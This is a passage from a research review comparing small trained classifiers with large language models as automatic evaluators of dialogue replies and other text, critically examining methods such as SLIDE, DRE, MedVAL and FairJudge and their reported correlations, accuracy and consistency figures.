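| GPT-4 | 80.43 | 97.40 | 88.91 |
| Small model, probability only | 83.25 | 93.11 | 88.19 |
| Small model, probability and distance | 91.83 | 90.28 | 91.05 |

Out of 100 good replies and 100 adversarial ones, GPT-4 would reject about 20 of the good replies and accept 3 of the adversarial ones. The small model would reject 8 good replies and accept 10 adversarial ones. Their overall accuracy is similar, but they make opposite kinds of mistake, so combining them could help.

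The small model was much better prepared than the LLMs. Its training data included 46,295 good and 46,295 adversarial replies from the same dataset, while the LLMs received a task description and five examples. Two of those examples may have been confusing, because they label a reply "Positive" although it only repeats a line someone has just said, such as "I'm glad to hear it" in answer to "I'm glad to hear it." This does not undermine the argument for task-specific training, but the test doesn't show how well GPT-4 would do with clearer examples or more of them.

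The cut-off also affects the comparison with GPT-4. With the probability alone, the small model was slightly less accurate overall than GPT-4. With the distance added, it accepted 8.6 percentage points more of the good replies and rejected 2.8 points fewer of the adversarial ones. A cut-off of 0.5 is lenient on a scale that runs to 2. A reply with s_d = 0.4 scores at least 0.6, so it counts as good even if the classifier gives it zero probability of being good. Zhao and colleagues report that 0.5 gave the highest accuracy of the values they tried. GPT-4 had no adjustable cut-off because it could answer only "Positive" or "Negative". A fairer way to test the supposed difference would be to adjust both evaluators until they rejected the same share of adversarial replies, then compare how many good ones they accepted.

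The one-to-many problem does not fully explain GPT-4's rejections either. The LLMs in this test saw the conversation and the reply but no reference, so they could not have rejected a reply for differing from one. They may instead have applied a narrower standard of what fits. A worked case in the 2025 paper also suggests that an LLM can accept a reply that differs from the reference. The question is "What's your favorite season?", the reference answer is about autumn, and the candidate praises winter. BLEU-1 gives the candidate 1.2 out of 5, but the LLM alone gives it 4.0.

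Other research suggests that large models are not generally good at spotting bad output. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 LLMs judged feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school students. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, the reverse of the pattern on DailyDialog++. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

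Differences between the tasks could explain this reversal. An adversarial reply is off topic, and the LLMs were instructed to look for off-topic replies that borrow words from the conversation. Invalid feedback on a program is on topic and often plausible, so a judge has to work out what the code does to find the mistake. Bad replies also made up half of the DailyDialog++ test, but only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. At that rate, a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches only 25% of invalid feedback is still right about 91% of the time.

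The strengths that Zhao and colleagues describe may therefore apply only to judging whether a reply fits a conversation. If an LLM already accepts too much, adding a small model with the same tendency would not help.

### How SLIDE combines the two scores

SLIDE asks the LLM to score the reply separately, then chooses the final score by this rule:

| Condition | Final score |
|---|---|
| Small-model score is at least 0.5 | Small-model score |
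| LLM score is below 0.5 | LLM score |
| Otherwise | Average of the two |

The idea is to trust the small model when it accepts a reply and the LLM when it rejects one. Reply A has a small-model score of 1.7. If the LLM gives it 2.5, the final score is 1.7.

The conditions overlap, however. If the LLM gives reply A only 0.3, the small model has accepted the reply and the LLM has rejected it, so the rule allows both 1.7 and 0.3 as the final score. Programmers would usually read such a list from top to bottom, which makes the score 1.7. The LLM's score would then matter only for replies that the small model had rejected. This is a serious limitation, because the small model wrongly accepts nearly 10% of adversarial replies and GPT-4, which wrongly accepts under 3%, could never correct those mistakes. If the LLM's rejection were checked first, it could correct them, but it would also overrule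 the small model on good replies that only the small model had recognised.

An example from the 2024 paper shows the kind of reply that an LLM evaluator can underrate and that the method should score higher. One speaker mentions the Dragon Boat Festival, the other asks when it is, and the first gives the date. The candidate reply is "I did not hear about that." Human raters gave it an average of 4.70 out of 5. G-EVAL, the LLM evaluator that uses explicit criteria, gave it 2.25 with GPT-4 and 2.50 with GPT-3.5. The small model alone and SLIDE with GPT-4 both gave it 5.00.

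SLIDE with GPT-3.5 gave the same reply 4.30. If the rule were applied from top to bottom, the small model's score would decide the result, and changing the LLM would make no difference. The printed rule does not explain the gap, which may exist because the researchers rescaled the scores in this example to run from 1 to 5.

In another example, a couple argue about who would look after a pet, and the candidate reply is "Will you look after me once I get old?" Human raters gave this adversarial reply 2.00. The small model alone also gave it 2.00, and G-EVAL with GPT-4 gave it 2.25, so the combined method, SLIDE with GPT-4, was not needed here. SLIDE gave the reply 2.40, slightly further from the human rating than either.

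The two models' scores may also be on different scales. The prompt in the 2024 paper uses a scale from 0 to 1, while the 2025 paper gives a SLIDE prompt with a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers rescaled scores only for the worked examples. With the wider scale, a mediocre reply could rank above a better one. Suppose the small model rejects a reply with a score of 0.4 and the LLM gives it 2 out of 5. Its final score is the average, 1.2. A reply that the small model accepts with a score of 1.0 keeps that score, so it ranks lower.

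### SLIDE's agreement with human ratings

Zhao and colleagues tested SLIDE on 1,800 pairs of conversations and replies, 600 from each of three datasets. DailyDialog++ has adversarial replies written by people. PersonaChat, whose speakers have assigned personalities, and TopicalChat, whose conversations are based on background knowledge, lacked such replies, so GPT-4 wrote five good and five adversarial replies for each conversation. People checked 1,200 of these replies and judged more than 98% appropriate.

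Three annotators rated every pair from 1 to 5 for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness in the facts of the conversation. The researchers averaged the four ratings. Agreement among the annotators was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53.

The table shows Pearson correlations with these ratings. In each cell, the first number is for the LLM alone and the second is for SLIDE. The Claude 3 results are from the 2025 paper.

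| Model | DailyDialog++ | PersonaChat | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.518 → 0.727 | 0.506 → 0.692 | 0.590 → 0.696 |
| Gemini | 0.660 → 0.760 | 0.719 → 0.701 | 0.701 → 0.713 |
| Claude 3 | 0.674 → 0.688 | 0.721 → 0.712 | 0.704 → 0.721 |
| GPT-4 | 0.709 → 0.773 | 0.737 → 0.713 | 0.745 → 0.711 |
| Small model alone | 0.728 | 0.711 | 0.741 |

SLIDE raised GPT-4's correlation on DailyDialog++ from 0.709 to 0.773, the best result in the table, but lowered it on the other two datasets. On TopicalChat, SLIDE with GPT-4 also did worse than the small model alone.

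Zhao and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the test data. GPT-4 wrote the replies for PersonaChat and TopicalChat, which they argue gives it an advantage when it scores them. That could explain why GPT-4 did so well alone. The explanation is less convincing for Gemini and Claude 3, which did not write the replies but also did slightly better alone on PersonaChat than as part of SLIDE. The small model may have had an advantage too, because its training data for those datasets came from GPT-4.

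The comparison with the small model alone is more damaging to the case for combining the two models. SLIDE beat both of its parts in only two of the twelve model-dataset combinations, Gemini and GPT-4 on DailyDialog++. GPT-3.5 did much better with SLIDE than without it, but the small model alone matched or beat that result on all three datasets, so adding GPT-3.5 to it gave no benefit.

### How DRE works

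DRE uses the same small model but brings its output in twice, once before the LLM answers and once afterwards.

Before the LLM scores a reply, it receives the small model's probability, its distance measure and their sum. The prompt defines good and adversarial replies and gives the accuracy of the small model and GPT-4 on the classification test. The LLM then returns its own score for the reply and an "influence" score, which is meant to show how much the small model's output affected its judgment. Zhao and colleagues call this stage interior refinement.

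The next stage, exterior refinement, adjusts the LLM's score. It starts from the small model's score, now called s_c, and multiplies it by the influence score, s_Inf:

s_c = 1 − s_d + s_p

c = s_c × s_Inf

The text states that this product, c, adjusts the LLM's score. The final equation, however, leaves out the influence score:

final score = s_c × LLM score

For reply A, s_c is again 1.7. Suppose the LLM scores the reply 2.5 out of 5 and reports an influence of 0.5. The method in the text lowers the score to 1.7 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.125, while the final equation raises it to 1.7 × 2.5 = 4.25.

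The final equation fits the stated purpose better. Zhao and colleagues want a coefficient above 1 to raise the score of a good reply that the LLM has scored too low. If the influence score runs from 0 to 1, multiplying by it works against this. An LLM that ignored the small model's output and gave an influence score of 0 would have its score for the reply reduced to 0, however good the reply was. The researchers also tested the coefficient with LLMs that had not been given the small model's output, so there would have been no influence score to include.

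The final equation can produce scores outside the original scale. If the LLM gives reply A 4.5 out of 5, the result is 7.65. Correlations do not reveal this because they ignore the scale, which is the weakness Han and colleagues set out to address. Anyone using DRE to decide whether a reply deserved at least 4 out of 5 would first have to rescale its output and check it against human ratings.

### DRE's results by model

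The researchers excluded GPT-4 from this test because it had written many of the replies. They used GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and three open models of about 70 billion parameters each. They tested each LLM in four versions: alone, with the small model's output in its prompt, with only the coefficient applied to its score, and with the full method. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings.

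| LLM | Dataset | Alone | Prompt only | Coefficient only | Full DRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DailyDialog++ | 0.448 | 0.459 | 0.723 | 0.744 |
| | PersonaChat | 0.606 | 0.472 | 0.706 | 0.729 |
| | TopicalChat | 0.643 | 0.624 | 0.725 | 0.742 |
| Claude 3 | DailyDialog++ | 0.670 | 0.617 | 0.742 | 0.753 |
| | PersonaChat | 0.629 | 0.585 | 0.724 | 0.730 |
| | TopicalChat | 0.638 | 0.614 | 0.732 | 0.747 |
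| Gemini | DailyDialog++ | 0.615 | 0.574 | 0.717 | 0.748 |
| | PersonaChat | 0.703 | 0.671 | 0.732 | 0.752 |
| | TopicalChat | 0.611 | 0.606 | 0.660 | 0.726 |
| Llama 3.3 | DailyDialog++ | 0.635 | 0.685 | 0.677 | 0.699 |
| | PersonaChat | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.616 |
| | TopicalChat | 0.642 | 0.664 | 0.652 | 0.674 |
| Qwen 2.5 | DailyDialog++ | 0.648 | 0.668 | 0.657 | 0.694 |
| | PersonaChat | 0.559 | 0.572 | 0.666 | 0.686 |
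| | TopicalChat | 0.551 | 0.599 | 0.621 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DailyDialog++ | 0.670 | 0.673 | 0.643 | 0.703 |
| | PersonaChat | 0.662 | 0.667 | 0.646 | 0.705 |
| | TopicalChat | 0.636 | 0.626 | 0.657 | 0.671 |

The full method had the highest correlation in every row. For the three commercial models, the coefficient alone accounted for most of the gain, except with Gemini on TopicalChat. Only adding the small model's output to the prompt lowered the correlation in eight of nine cases, including from 0.606 to 0.472 for GPT-3.5 on PersonaChat. Measured by Spearman's ρ, however, the prompt alone improved GPT-3.5's ranking of the replies on all three datasets, slightly on some and clearly on others.

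The open models responded differently. The extra information in the prompt raised the correlation in eight of nine cases, though often only slightly, while the coefficient alone had mixed effects. It raised Qwen's correlation on PersonaChat from 0.559 to 0.666 but lowered DeepSeek's results on two datasets. Zhao and colleagues take this as a reason to use both stages. They do not explain why the same coefficient helps some models so much more than others.

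The gains look much smaller when compared with the small model alone, which scored 0.728, 0.711 and 0.741 on the three datasets. DRE with a commercial model beat it in eight of nine cases, by 0.001 to 0.041. DRE with an open model had a lower Pearson correlation than the small model in all nine cases, and on Spearman's ρ only Llama and Qwen did better, both on DailyDialog++. The size of these LLMs does not make them unsuitable as judges, since Han and colleagues' most human-like judges included models of 30 to 72 billion parameters. But on the researchers' own hardware, Llama and Qwen each took about a minute per reply, and DeepSeek took about three. At those speeds, 1,800 replies take 30 to 90 hours, whereas training the small model took almost three hours.

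Small differences in the table may also be due to chance. For a correlation of 0.74 measured on 600 replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.77. Two methods tested on the same replies can be compared more precisely than this interval suggests, but the papers give no intervals for the differences between methods. The scores on TopicalChat, 0.742 for DRE with GPT-3.5 and 0.741 for the small model, are therefore little evidence that DRE is better.

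Another problem is that the 2025 paper probably compares DRE and SLIDE on different versions of the replies. Native speakers revised the replies in the evaluation set to make them sound more human, and annotators then scored the revised versions. But the results for BLEU, the small model and most versions of SLIDE match the 2024 figures to three decimal places, which suggests that they come from the original replies.

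The figures for an LLM alone also vary. Gemini has a correlation of 0.701 on TopicalChat in the comparison with SLIDE, but 0.611 in the comparison with DRE. The full DRE result of 0.726 is 0.115 above the lower figure but only 0.025 above the higher one.

Another test suggests that the small model does not need training data from every dataset. The researchers trained it only on DailyDialog++ and used it to help the open models on PersonaChat and TopicalChat. DRE still had a higher correlation than each LLM alone, and most results were close to those with the fully trained small model. The largest drop was for Qwen on PersonaChat, from 0.686 to 0.643. This is encouraging for anyone who lacks labelled examples for a new kind of conversation. But the researchers did not run this test with the commercial models, on which DRE worked best, and they do not report how this small model did by itself.

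### A reply about the Great Wall

One of the worked cases in the 2025 paper concerns the question "How was your weekend trip to Paris?" The candidate reply praises the Great Wall and the Chinese food. Here are its scores out of 5, next to those for a good reply about the Eiffel Tower:

| Evaluator | Eiffel Tower reply | Great Wall reply |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, probability only | 3.7 | 3.4 |
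| LLM alone | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| LLM with prompt only | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| LLM with coefficient only | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Full DRE | 4.8 | 1.2 |

DRE clearly gives the best result here, but the case does not fit the theory behind DRE. An LLM is supposed to be good at rejecting bad replies, yet it gave this one a score of 4.3. The small model's probability hardly differed between the two replies either.

It is also unclear how the final equation produced 1.2. The coefficient alone lowered the LLM's score from 4.3 to 3.0, a reduction of about 30%. The same reduction would lower the prompt-only version's 3.7 to about 2.6. The remaining drop to 1.2 could come from a low influence score, if the researchers did include it, or from the rescaling they applied to these examples.

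### Better agreement and fewer hallucinations

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the higher correlations that task-specific knowledge can reduce hallucination. Neither paper counts hallucinations, and counting them would have been difficult because there are no rationales to check for invented flaws or misdescribed replies. The prompt in the 2024 paper asks for "scores ONLY", and the SLIDE prompt in the 2025 paper tells the LLM not to explain its answer.

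The classification test comes closest to measuring errors a reader could check, because "Positive" and "Negative" have stated meanings. But it tests the small and large models separately, so it cannot show whether guidance from the small model makes the large one hallucinate less.

DRE's four versions would be a good basis for such a test because they have the same LLM score the same replies with and without help. The researchers would have to ask for a rationale each time and check its statements against the conversation. Only the information in the prompt could change what the LLM wrote, because the coefficient, which produced most of the improvement for the commercial models, multiplies the score after the LLM has finished. If GPT-3.5 gave reply A a 2.5 because it "recommends a visit to the vet", the coefficient could raise the score to 4.25, but the rationale would still contain the false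 claim about the vet.

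## The case for replacing the large evaluator with a small trained one

In the tests of SLIDE and DRE, the small classifier alone agreed with human raters about as well as most combinations of it with a large evaluator, and it was far cheaper to run. These results suggest that a simpler remedy is to drop the large evaluator and keep only the small model.

The case is strongest for a model that outputs only a label or a score. It cannot misdescribe a reply because it writes no description. Training can teach it the standard for a particular task, and it can score thousands of texts cheaply and give the same text the same score every time.

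### What a classifier without a rationale can still get wrong

A classifier's label can still be a false claim about the candidate. If the classifier labels "The owner adopted a dog on Saturday" as unsupported when the owner's message supports it, the classifier has reported a flaw that does not exist.

Tests of hallucination detectors count these false alarms together with missed hallucinations, but only the false alarms approximate evaluator hallucination. A detector can therefore score well and still report hallucinations that aren't there.

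Leaving out the rationale may also make the verdict worse. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked 13 LLMs to compare pairs of answers, first with an explanation before the verdict and then with the verdict alone. On the easier of their two test sets, ten of the 13 contradicted themselves more often without the explanation, and the other three, including DeepSeek-V3, did so less often.

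These were general models with no special training in answering directly. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to work both with and without a written explanation. They report that it loses only a little accuracy when it gives the verdict alone.

### Learning the standard from examples

A general model's standards for what is harmful, correct or well written may differ from the user's. An animal shelter, for example, might want every reply about a hiding dog to include a question about whether the dog is eating. The shelter could put that rule in a prompt, but other preferences are easier to show in examples than to write down.

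Labelled examples can be ambiguous too. If an acceptable reply is long and polite and an unacceptable reply to a different question is short and blunt, a model may learn to reward length. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a second answer to the same question that should receive the opposite label. In one example, a user asks how to pickpocket a stranger and the original answer gives advice, so the added answer refuses. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes the new answers, and DeepSeek-R1 compares each one with the original twice, with the order swapped the second time. The pair enters the training data only if both comparisons give the intended result.

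The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, separately for each of six criteria. They trained each version on roughly 400 to 700 labelled answers and pairs made from those answers. In the test, they gave the judge one answer at a time. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100.

| Criterion | Qwen3-8B before training | Trained on single answers | Trained on single answers and pairs | GPT 5.6 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
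|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as human-written | 64.0 | 71.0 | 74.2 | 35.9 | 53.9 |
| No criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 91.3 | 72.5 | 68.7 |
| No harmful content | 76.4 | 88.6 | 89.6 | 83.7 | 75.4 |
| No hallucination | 88.7 | 94.9 | 99.6 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Correct tool settings | 71.6 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| Correct answer | 78.5 | 94.5 | 97.7 | 85.7 | 90.6 |
| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 76.1 | 78.6 |

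Ordinary fine-tuning on single answers accounts for 13.4 points of the improvement, and training on pairs adds another 2.5. The trained model beat both commercial models, GPT 5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on five of the six criteria. This is the best recent evidence for replacing the large evaluator, because both commercial models were only slightly behind their makers' newest models when the study appeared. However, they received the same written criteria but no labelled examples, and each was run only once.

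The source for the first row records whether a person or a model wrote each text, but Zangooei and colleagues replaced that record with a majority vote of five LLMs on whether the text reads as AI-written. The small judge learned to predict this vote, which shows that labels can teach a judge a particular standard, but the vote may be wrong about who wrote the text. Without this row, the small judge's lead over the better commercial model falls from 11.8 points to 9.5, so the unusual label explains little of the overall result.

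### Why the pairs help

An earlier method, used for the judge Prometheus 2, trains one model on single answers and another on pairs, then averages their parameters. Zangooei and colleagues instead train one model on both kinds of example, and they use an approximation to explain when this should work better. For a single parameter, joint training settles at:

(w × h₁ × p₁ + (1 − w) × h₂ × p₂) / (w × h₁ + (1 − w) × h₂)

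Here p₁ is the best parameter value for judging single answers, and p₂ is the best value for judging pairs. The share of single-answer examples is w, and h₁ and h₂ measure how sharply each task's error rises as the parameter moves away from that task's best value.

Suppose p₁ is 0, p₂ is 1 and the examples are split evenly. If h₁ is 9 and h₂ is 1, joint training settles at 0.5 / 5 = 0.1, close to p₁, the best value for single answers. Averaging the two models with equal weight gives 0.5, because it moves every parameter halfway, including those that hardly matter for comparing pairs. If h₁ and h₂ are equal, the two methods give the same result.

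Training on pairs that differ only in whether they meet the criterion should strongly affect the parameters that matter for it and have little effect on the rest. In the experiment, joint training beat averaging on all six criteria at each of the three weights tested. This result fits the explanation, although the researchers did not measure the h values.

### Standards borrowed from a larger model

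Fine-tuning does not always teach a model a human standard. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) describes MedVAL, a method for training judges of medical texts, such as summaries of radiology reports, on data that no physician labelled. The judge compares the text with its source, lists errors and assigns a risk level from 1 (none) to 4 (high).

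GPT-4o wrote a clean version and an altered version of each text, with instructions for how serious the errors in the altered version should be. It then rated both versions. The researchers calculated how well the ratings fitted the instructions:

consistency = 1 − (c² + (e − δ)² + (e − c − δ)²) / 6

The intended severity, δ, is 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and c and e are GPT-4o's ratings of the clean and altered versions. Of the 2,000 examples, the 1,131 with a consistency of at least 0.9 stayed in the training data.

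This filter is fairly loose. If the errors should have a severity of 0.67 and GPT-4o rates them 0.33, consistency is 1 − (0.34² + 0.34²) / 6, or about 0.96. The filter keeps the example, so the small model learns the lower rating as the correct answer and is largely learning to imitate GPT-4o.

Twelve physicians graded 840 texts for the test. Training raised the macro-F1 of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 42.8 to 52.7 on the four risk levels. GPT-4o, then more than a year old, scored 54.5 without further training, and Claude Sonnet 4, then new, scored 54.2. Coming within two points of both is a good result for a model that runs on an ordinary graphics card, particularly for hospitals that cannot send records to an outside company.

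The evidence that the small model tracks physicians closely comes from 190 radiology summaries, where its grades had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs. Its macro-F1 on the same task was only 0.56, so it often ordered the texts correctly but gave them the wrong level. Aali and colleagues also report that GPT-4o performed about as well as a single physician, allowing for a shortfall of up to 5 F1 points. They tested no other judge this way, and used only the 90 texts that several physicians had graded.

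A simpler comparison groups levels 1 and 2 as safe and levels 3 and 4 as unsafe. Training reduced the share of safe texts that the small model wrongly flagged from 35.7% to 24.8%. The trained model also caught slightly fewer unsafe texts, 83.9% instead of 85.8%. GPT-4o without this training caught 83.5% of the unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 13.9% of the safe ones. Even after training, replacing GPT-4o with the small model would therefore mean more false alarms.

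### How closely the test resembles the training data

A small model can do well on a test because it has learned the task, or because it has learned how the researchers made the examples. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026) provides a useful check on this. Chundru and Biswas fine-tuned DeBERTa on HaluEval, a collection of 30,000 responses, half of which contain hallucinations that ChatGPT was told to write. Given a question or prompt, a source text and a response, the model outputs the probability that the response contains a hallucination. It writes no rationale, and the study does not compare it with a large evaluator.

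The researchers trained the model on 70% of the collection and tested it on 15%. It reached an F1 of 0.915 overall. They then tested the same model again without the source text:

| Task | F1 with source | F1 without source |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Summarization | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |

For summaries, the model clearly depends on the source. Without it, the model's F1 was 0.73. Half of the responses contain hallucinations, so a program that labelled every response as hallucinated would score almost as well, with an F1 of 0.67. The reported F1 of 0.96 is probably a little too high, because the paper gives an accuracy of 94.0% for summaries, which allows an F1 of at most 0.943 when the two labels are equally common.

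For question answering, the model hardly needs the source. Chundru and Biswas suggest that false answers often contain implausible names or numbers, which a model can detect from the question and answer. But ChatGPT wrote only the false answers, so the model may instead be detecting traces of how they were generated. If the false answers tend to be longer, for example, length alone would help identify them. A test in which one model wrote both the true and the false answers would help separate these explanations.

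The difference matters when developers use such a detector to improve another model. Chundru and Biswas trained a small chatbot to prefer HaluEval's true answers to its false ones, and the share of its responses that the detector labelled as hallucinated fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. The chatbot may have become more truthful, but it may also have learned to avoid the style of ChatGPT's false answers, which would lower the share if the detector had learned to flag that style. The researchers acknowledge that the detector and the chatbot's training pairs come from the same collection.

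Although the detector generated no text, it still labelled nearly all the biomedical claims from another dataset as hallucinated, and was right only 34.9% of the time.

The test of counterfactual pairs has a similar weakness. Zangooei and colleagues also used HaluEval for their hallucination criterion, on which the trained judge scored 99.6, and they did not repeat the test without the source. For correct answers, they used questions that each have a true and a false answer, and split the answers randomly between training and testing. The judge could therefore be trained on a question's true answer and then tested on its false one. Its lead over the commercial models may be smaller on questions that were not in its training data.

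MedVAL's test was stricter in one respect, because three of its six tasks did not appear in training. The small model improved on two of these (simplifying radiology reports and translating hospital records into Spanish), but on the third, writing notes from conversations between doctors and patients, its F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.49. The same instructions for inserting errors produced both the training and test texts, so even the new tasks contained kinds of error the model had seen in training.

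FairJudge comes in versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and its training data come from JudgeLM's training records. The best evidence for it comes from PandaLM, a separate test set with human labels. The 8-billion-parameter version agreed with those labels on 76.8% of comparisons, up from 69.6% before training. Qwen2.5-72B, which is nine times larger, agreed on 72.8%, more often than the two smaller versions of FairJudge. On JudgeLM's own test set, which resembles the training data more closely, Qwen2.5-72B had slightly higher agreement than any version of FairJudge, although the 8-billion-parameter version had a higher macro-F1.

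Yang and colleagues show that FairJudge, a small trained judge, can match human labels better than a much larger general model. But the largest models in the comparison, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, both date from 2024, and the study did not test FairJudge against the leading commercial models of 2026.

### Cost and repeatability

A small judge can run very quickly, especially if it gives only a verdict. On one graphics card, the largest FairJudge model took 16 minutes and 52 seconds to judge 1,000 examples with full explanations, and 1 minute and 19 seconds without them. The smallest took 18 seconds without explanations.

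Labeling training data adds to the cost of setting up the judge. When Chundru and Biswas trained DeBERTa on about 5,300 examples, a quarter of the training data, its F1 was 0.70. That is barely better than calling everything a hallucination, though they describe that much data as enough for a usable detector. The much smaller training sets for Qwen3-8B suggest that a larger pre-trained model may need fewer labels.

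An encoder that scores each reply separately is also very consistent. If it gives reply A 0.93 and reply B 0.12, A wins whichever reply is presented first. Its scores also can't produce a loop in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Adding randomness can make it less consistent. The most accurate version of the DeBERTa detector averages 20 runs instead of using one, with different parts of the network switched off at random in each, which raises accuracy from 91.3% to 93.2%.

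Small generative judges can be much less consistent. Feng and colleagues measured this with 650 questions and six answers to each. They presented all 15 possible pairs of answers in both orders and calculated:

instability = pairs whose verdict does not reverse when the order does / 15

A tie in both orders counts as consistent. Six models of different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while a single model wrote all six answers in the hard set, so those answers differed less. The researchers compiled the questions independently of the judges' training data. The table gives each judge's average instability before and after its specialized training; lower is better.

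| Trained judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | 0.530 → 0.245 | 0.687 → 0.490 |
| JudgeLRM-3B | 0.530 → 0.515 | 0.687 → 0.757 |
| M-Prometheus-7B | 0.429 → 0.213 | 0.815 → 0.528 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 0.429 → 0.369 | 0.815 → 0.643 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 0.399 → 0.368 | 0.765 → 0.592 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 → 0.125 | 0.573 → 0.440 |

Training usually helps, but how much it helps depends heavily on the method and data. M-Prometheus-3B and JudgeLRM-3B started from the same model. Training more than halved M-Prometheus-3B's instability on the easy set, while JudgeLRM-3B barely improved there and became worse on the hard set. Feng and colleagues suspect that JudgeLRM inherited biases from its training data, and that the smaller version was more vulnerable to them.

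The best large model in the study, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 0.072 on the easy set and 0.250 on the hard one, much better than every trained judge. GPT-5-Chat scored 0.143 and 0.436, about the same as Skywork-Critic. Both large models were recent at the time, though newer ones have since replaced them. The starting model also matters, since a newer 4-billion-parameter model without judge training was more consistent than either version of M-Prometheus.

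Consistency is only partial evidence of quality, since a program that called every pair a tie would have an instability of zero. Among 13 general models, those with lower instability tended to make fewer errors on questions with known answers (Spearman correlation 0.89). That comparison did not include the trained judges, and training a model to be consistent could make it repeat the same mistake more reliably.

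### Small judges that write rationales

Several of these small judges explain their verdicts, so they lack the main protection of a label-only classifier. The Qwen3-8B judges write a rationale before giving a verdict. For training, Zangooei and colleagues kept the model's own rationales when they led to the right verdict, and used one from DeepSeek-R1 when the model could not produce one that did. They did not check whether the rationales were true, so a rationale that invented a flaw in a bad answer could become a training example.

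FairJudge's final stage of training also leaves the explanation unchecked. When the model compares two answers and gives a full explanation, it receives 2 points if its verdict matches the reference scores and 0 if it does not, regardless of whether the explanation is accurate. Yang and colleagues report agreement and consistency but do not count false statements. The consistency test by Feng and colleagues also uses only the verdicts.

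MedVAL comes closer to testing rationales, because both the judges and the physicians listed the errors they found. The main results score only the risk levels, but Aali and colleagues print a few of the lists. In one case, a radiology report finds no focal air space opacity (a cloudy area on the scan) to suggest pneumonia. The summary correctly includes "No air space opacity", but it wrongly suggests pneumonia and puts calcium deposits in the wrong blood vessel. Before training, GPT-4o listed as an error that the summary "incorrectly states there is no air space opacity", although that statement was correct. After training, it listed the two real errors and no longer included the false one.

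A study of evaluator hallucination would need to count changes like this one. The printed cases do not show how often training removes an invented flaw or adds one, because the researchers chose cases in which training had corrected the verdict. The model in these cases was also GPT-4o fine-tuned with MedVAL, not the 4-billion-parameter model that might replace GPT-4o.

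## The case for keeping a general evaluator and giving it better evidence

A small trained judge learns its standard from labelled examples, so it may do badly when the standard, the format or the kind of text changes. Suppose an animal shelter has trained a judge to score replies to new dog owners. If the shelter later wants to compare two replies, or to check replies about cats for medical errors, it will probably need new labels and more training. With a general evaluator, it can often just change the prompt.

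Supporters of general evaluators accept that these models can lack knowledge about a task, but argue that users can supply it in the prompt as annotated examples, a reference answer or retrieved documents. DRE adds a small model's prediction instead. The case for general evaluators depends on trained judges being too narrow for general use, and on the added evidence making a large model more accurate.

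### Four trained judges on one another's tests

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that trained judges are narrow. Huang and colleagues tested four fine-tuned judges with 7 or 13 billion parameters. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to score a single answer, and Auto-J to do both. All four had matched GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on their developers' test sets, which mostly resembled the training data. Huang and colleagues also ran each judge on the other judges' test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible.

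The table's first three results columns show the percentage of correct pairwise verdicts, and the last shows the Pearson correlation for single scores.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.39 | 68.17 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.44 | 68.97 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.79 | 72.17 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.58 | 29.03 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
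| Prometheus-13B, grading each answer separately | 54.24 | 45.25 | 47.8 | – |
| GPT-4 | 84.24 | 75.78 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

Prometheus-13B did better than GPT-4 on its own test, but it chose the right answer in only 24.58% of the JudgeLM pairs. A random choice among "first", "second" and "tie" would be right about a third of the time, so the model probably often failed to give a usable verdict. When the researchers had it grade each answer separately and compared the two scores, its accuracy rose to 54.24%. The unfamiliar format explains about half of the gap between Prometheus and JudgeLM. Some of the remaining errors may come from equal scores, which give no winner.

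New content affected Prometheus's performance much less than a new format did. Its correlation was 0.869 on test examples classed as out-of-distribution (unlike its training examples) and 0.864 on the rest.

Auto-J, which had learned both ways of judging, beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, so not every result in the table is evidence of narrowness. The source of the labels matters too. GPT-4 labelled the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, which may have raised its own score, particularly on the JudgeLM test. On the other two tests, which people labelled, GPT-4 beat Auto-J, the best of the trained judges, by only 3 to 4 points.

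The gap was wider on MT-Bench, whose conversations have several turns. The four judges, all trained on single exchanges, were right on 48.7% to 55.2% of these comparisons, while GPT-4 was right on 66.9%.

### Misleading fluency and single criteria

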